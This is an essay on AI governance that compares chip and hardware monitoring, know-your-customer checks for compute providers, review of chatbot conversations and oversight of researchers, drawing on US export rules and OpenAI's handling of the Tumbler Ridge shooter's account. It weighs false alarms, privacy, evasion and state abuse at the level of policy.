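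DNA screening depends on a list of known dangers, and no such list exists for training runs. SecureDNA can compare an encrypted fragment with an encrypted hazard because both are fixed sequences. A regulator couldn't screen training programs the same way, because a program alone doesn't show whether the model will be dangerous.

Chips are in some ways easier to monitor than uranium or synthetic DNA. A chip can sign a message to prove which chip it is and answer a ping sent from another country, whereas a drum of uranium needs a seal, a camera and a visit from an inspector. A handful of companies make almost all advanced chips, while many more firms around the world can synthesise DNA.

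Someone who wants plutonium, medicine or DNA has to take delivery of it, so tracking the object usually leads to the person who has it. But a customer can rent a chip in Texas from another continent, so a chip regulator also needs identity checks on customers, like those in the new DNA rules.

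## Comparing object monitoring with monitoring people

A regulator might know where every AI chip is, and roughly what it is doing, but not who is using it or why. Cloud providers can learn some of this by checking customers' identities, and AI companies can do so by reading what users write. Some supporters of an international halt to AI development also want to keep track of researchers.

### Know-your-customer checks

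Know-your-customer rules require a seller to establish who its customer is. Banks have followed such rules for decades to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government apply them to companies that rent out computing power. The rules would apply only above a threshold, which the government would keep adjusting to cover the riskiest frontier projects and leave other developers alone. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. This allows more precise control than an export ban, because a provider can turn away one customer without cutting off a whole country.

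The Commerce Department proposed something much broader in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, with exemptions for providers that followed good security practices. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, so the rule would probably have affected many Americans too.

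When the department first requested comments, in 2021, providers usually asked new customers for little more than an email address and a means of payment. Most respondents worried about the cost of doing more, and some thought the checks would be useless because hackers could get around them. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025, and there seems to be no final version. By that March, President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the duty to report AI training.

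Some cloud providers now check customers' identities. The Paypers' *Hetzner integrates iDenfy KYC for cloud onboarding verification* describes how new customers of Hetzner, a German hosting company, submit a government identity document and a selfie. Software compares the two and checks that the selfie shows a live person. The software's maker claims 99.8 per cent accuracy. If every error were the rejection of an honest customer, a provider with a million honest customers would wrongly reject 2,000 of them. The check also collects a face scan, even from someone who may only want to host a hobby website, and a face scan is more personal than anything in a registry of data-centre chips.

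### The Remote Access Security Act and rented chips

The United States began to care more about cloud customers when Chinese companies started renting chips they couldn't buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how demand for advanced chips moved to neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing power to China. In one case, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly rented servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 Nvidia chips, in a deal worth about $100 million. According to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. The chips would have passed a location check because they were in Indonesia.

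The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote use of controlled chips, as well as their export, and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. But Eastland reports that another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would also limit remote access, and that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

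| Measure | What it does about remote customers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal of 2024 | Makes American cloud providers identify foreign customers | Apparently never finalised |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House but not the Senate |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
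| AI Overwatch Act | Restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | Cleared for the defence bill but not yet law |

BIS acted without waiting for Congress. Its November rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold.

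A supplier should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, to show that it did not know of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's failure to answer is a red flag that the supplier must resolve before selling. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts chips used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do.

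This limit is much tighter than Nvidia's own. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, Nvidia has indicated it won't sell to customers who rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies. An operator with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and satisfied Nvidia, although that is about 65 times the new threshold.

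A Chinese developer could still try to rent 700 chips from each of ten operators. BIS counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share work and data as a unified whole, but it might be hard to show that the data centres of ten unrelated companies are linked. A developer could also rent through a front company in a permitted country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that suppliers may therefore have to investigate their customers' customers.

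The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to say that selling computing capacity was not an export, and that it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. If a court found that BIS lacks the authority to issue the rule, either of the pending bills could supply it.

### Reviewing what AI users write

Identity checks show who is renting computing power, but not what someone with an ordinary chatbot account intends to do with the answers. To find dangerous users, AI companies scan conversations with software, and staff read the ones it flags.

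In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described gun violence scenarios. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Some saw the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, according to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

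On 10 February 2026, the user is thought to have shot dead their mother and a sibling at home, then killed five children and an adult at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, before dying by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It said that it refers users to them only when there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that these conversations had not appeared to meet this standard. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) also reports that the company is cautious because unannounced police visits can distress people and reporting too many users raises privacy concerns.

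The ban had not worked either, because the shooter had a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the police released the shooter's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would get better at catching banned users who return, strengthen its rules on contacting police, and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement.

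Measuring chips could not have identified this person, because the conversations used a permitted model on a permitted cluster and processing them would have looked much like processing anyone else's. Reviewing users did produce a warning eight months before the attack, and the company then had to decide what to do about it.

It is harder to say whether calling the police would have prevented the shootings. Officers had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns. OpenAI also has not said how many other users wrote similar things in 2025 and never hurt anyone, so nobody outside the company can tell how many people it would have reported to the police under a lower standard. A standard that seems too high after one terrible case might still be right if lowering it would lead to thousands of pointless police visits, or wrong if it would lead to only a few dozen.

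Courts and regulators may get some answers. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case. OpenAI is challenging that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

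### Watching researchers

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, so MIRI's draft treaty would restrict some AI research, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly. Hardware checks would do little to enforce limits on research, because a researcher can work out an idea at a whiteboard and test it on a few chips, far below any threshold.

Interviewing researchers would cost little compared with watching the public. If a country had 10,000 relevant researchers (an invented figure), 100 interviewers could speak to each of them twice a year by holding 200 interviews apiece. But the interviewers would be looking for ideas, which a researcher could hide by not mentioning them. They might be better at noticing, for example, that 50 specialists had left their jobs at about the same time and wouldn't say where they now worked.

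The burden on each researcher could be heavy. The government would be monitoring them because of what they know, even though nobody had accused them of anything. A government with a list of its most valuable experts might also try to stop them from emigrating or publishing. Researchers who disliked this could move to a country outside the treaty, which would weaken the treaty, or give up AI research, which the treaty's supporters might welcome.

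Monitoring staff also helps guard against the theft of a model's weights. A thief may need only a few dozen chips to run the stolen copy, too few for most hardware checks to detect. The developer has a better chance of catching an insider before the copy is run by recording who opens the files, much as the NSA identified Reality Winner from its own printing and email records. This monitoring is narrower than tracking a whole profession because it covers a company's systems and the employees with access to them.

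### False alarms among 1.2 billion users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If software screened all of them every week and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of harmless users, it would flag about 120,000 innocent people a week. Inspectors checking 10,000 computing sites would have about 100 false alarms, even if their test's error rate were 100 times higher, at 1 per cent.

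The next table adds three assumptions, none of which is an estimate. In the week in question, 100 users are planning an attack and 10 sites are hiding a forbidden training run. Both tests catch 90 per cent of the real cases. Reading a flagged user's conversations takes 10 minutes, and investigating a site takes 32 hours.

| | Screening users | Checking sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1.2 billion | 10,000 |
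| False-alarm rate | 0.01% | 1% |
| False alarms | 120,000 | 100 |
| Real cases caught | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 12 |
| Staff needed to follow up in a week | 500 | 90 |

For alarms about users to be as reliable as alarms about sites, the software would have to flag only about one harmless user in 1.2 million. Human reviewers would reduce the false alarms, but even if they cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged, they would still refer 1,200 of them to the police every week, or about 62,000 a year.

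This comparison makes the site checks look better than they are, because the two systems detect different things. Checking sites would find none of the 100 people planning an attack. It would also miss one of the ten hidden runs, every site that isn't on the inspectors' list, and anyone running a dangerous model on a handful of chips at home. Its lower number of false alarms is a good reason to choose it over user screening only if the training runs are the greater danger, or if something else can deal with the attackers.

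A false alarm about a site can also expose many people if inspectors handle it badly. The imaginary data centre described earlier had 502 customers. If each of the 100 wrongly flagged sites had as many, and inspectors demanded all their customers' records, they would obtain information about 50,200 innocent customers. Some of these would be companies with millions of users.

### Privacy, evasion and abuse

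The table compares the four kinds of monitoring. It assumes that the hardware checks have a high threshold and don't collect prompts.

| | Hardware checks | Customer checks | Review of conversations | Watching researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Few | Few with a high threshold, millions without one | Over a billion at OpenAI alone | Perhaps thousands |
| Most intimate data | A small owner's address | Identity documents and face scans | Health, beliefs and private plans | Contacts, travel and unpublished work |
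| False alarms | Disrupt a business | Cost someone a service | Can bring police to someone's door | Can damage a career |
| Main cost | Site inspections, and new chips for stronger checks | Providers' paperwork | Staff to read flagged conversations | Interviewers |
| Easiest evasion | Small or unregistered clusters | Front companies and resellers | Second accounts and downloaded models | Silence or emigration |
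| Whom it deters most | Companies with assets to lose | Suppliers afraid of losing their licences | People who expect to be caught and punished | Researchers who want a public career |
| Likely abuse by a state | Denying computing power to its opponents | Excluding people by nationality | Finding critics | Controlling experts |

Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these forms of monitoring would deter people from using AI dangerously. A company that owns $1 billion worth of chips has a lot to lose by breaking a rule, and so do its executives. Fear of prosecution has little effect on someone who expects to die in an attack. Reviewing conversations may also deter the wrong people, such as someone with violent thoughts who would otherwise seek help.

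The cost of monitoring people is falling quickly. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argues that the expense of human reviewers once protected people, because it wasn't worthwhile for the police to read thousands of irrelevant records. If AI can do the reading for a tiny fraction of the price, the police have a reason to look at a hundred times as many. If software could review a week of one person's conversations for one cent, covering 1.2 billion users would cost $12 million a week. That is about 50 cents per person a year, compared with Bostrom's estimate of $140 for the freedom tag.

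The essay predicts that fears of terrorism and war will lead to mass surveillance, first for the most urgent purposes and later for less urgent ones. It recommends using similar technology to catch officials who abuse the system. The forecast is only an informed guess, but it undermines a common defence of hardware monitoring, that governments will choose it because watching everyone is too expensive. If watching everyone becomes affordable, laws will have to do more to limit it.

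A state could abuse either approach. It could use control of computing power to ruin a company or favour a political ally, and it could use access to conversations to find and punish individuals. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives the example of border officials who search a traveller's phone for links to terrorists and can just as easily see whether the traveller has criticised the president. Abuse of hardware controls is probably easier to notice, since a large company that loses its chips can complain in public and hire lawyers, while people may never learn that an official has read their conversations.

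### Three cases

The first case is a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Hardware checks are most likely to work here, because someone has to supply and power about 32,000 chips. Customer checks would help if the developer rented the chips under a false name, but not if it owned them. Reviewing the public's conversations would be almost useless, because the developer has no need to discuss the project with a rival's chatbot. The most useful information from people would come from an engineer who reported the project. Protecting that engineer isn't surveillance, because whistleblowers choose to speak.

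In the second case, four people use a public model to plan a biological attack. If they use a company's chatbot, the company's review of conversations might catch them, as OpenAI's system caught the Tumbler Ridge user, but they could open new accounts or disguise their questions as schoolwork. If they download a model and run it on their own computer, neither form of AI monitoring would be much use, because no company sees the conversations and the computer is far below any hardware threshold.

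These four people still need physical materials. A DNA supplier that screens orders could stop them without knowing anything about their conversations. Object monitoring can therefore help with small-scale misuse if it covers the right objects, which would be AI chips in the first case and synthetic DNA in the second. Monitoring chips or DNA would not have helped at Tumbler Ridge, where the danger was a shooting and the relevant objects were guns.

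The third case is a company that breaks its own commitments. If it promised not to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, a secure meter could show that it had exceeded that limit. If it promised to test a model before release, a chip could attest that the test program ran. But if the tests found a serious problem and the executives released the model anyway, proving that would take internal messages, minutes of meetings and the testimony of employees.

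OpenAI's promises after Tumbler Ridge are one example of such commitments. Tech Times UK reports that British Columbia's lawsuit accuses the company of not delivering the reforms it promised. The allegation is so far unproven, and no reading from a chip could settle it. Investigators need mostly the work documents of a few executives and safety staff. Screening 1.2 billion users would not show whether the company had kept its promises, although some of the records investigators need might quote users' conversations.

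### Using both

Supporters of combining hardware checks with customer checks can point out that each covers the other's worst gaps. Hardware checks can find a large project but not the person responsible. Customer checks can show that a Chinese company is renting chips in Indonesia, which pinging the chips can't do. A hardware threshold can also make customer checks less intrusive, because a hobbyist with a small server would not have to supply a face scan.

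A combined system could also follow the order of Garfinkel's bag search, with regulators monitoring hardware all the time and looking at records about people only after an alarm. If a meter showed an unlicensed run on one cluster, a judge could let investigators see who rented it in those 90 days. In the example above, this would mean examining the customers behind about 109 flagged sites instead of screening 1.2 billion people.

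A combined system may be no more private than its most intrusive part. A chip registry reveals little about individuals as long as other organisations hold the records that link chips to people. Customer checks create one of those links in advance, and reviewing conversations creates another. A government that could demand all the records could combine them for surveillance without building a new system. Shared suppliers can also connect separate systems. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* mentions American cities that have promised not to help with federal immigration enforcement but face pressure to join surveillance networks run by a contractor that cooperates with federal agencies.

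In only four years, American export controls on where chips go have partly become controls on who uses them. In 2022 they restricted the sale of chips to China. A year later they also covered chips sent to other countries for companies based in China. The rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to find out who owns a foreign data centre's customers, and perhaps who those customers serve. So far this mostly means collecting information about companies, which is much less intrusive than reading people's conversations.

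There seems to be no published survey asking whether people would rather governments monitored chips or AI users. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest recent figure, from an NBC exit poll in which more than half of American voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. We can infer very little from this about which kind of monitoring people would prefer. A useful survey would have to tell people what each system misses. Many might oppose having their conversations read until they heard about Tumbler Ridge, then change their minds again on learning how many innocent people the police might visit.

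A legislature that wanted to keep most of the privacy advantage could require a hardware alarm and a judge's approval before anyone linked a chip to a person. That would work for the secret training run and for some broken promises. It would not detect the four people planning a biological attack, because their computer would not set off an alarm. The legislature would have to rely on DNA suppliers, ordinary police work and whatever review AI companies do of their own users to catch them, or drop the alarm requirement and accept routine screening of everyone.
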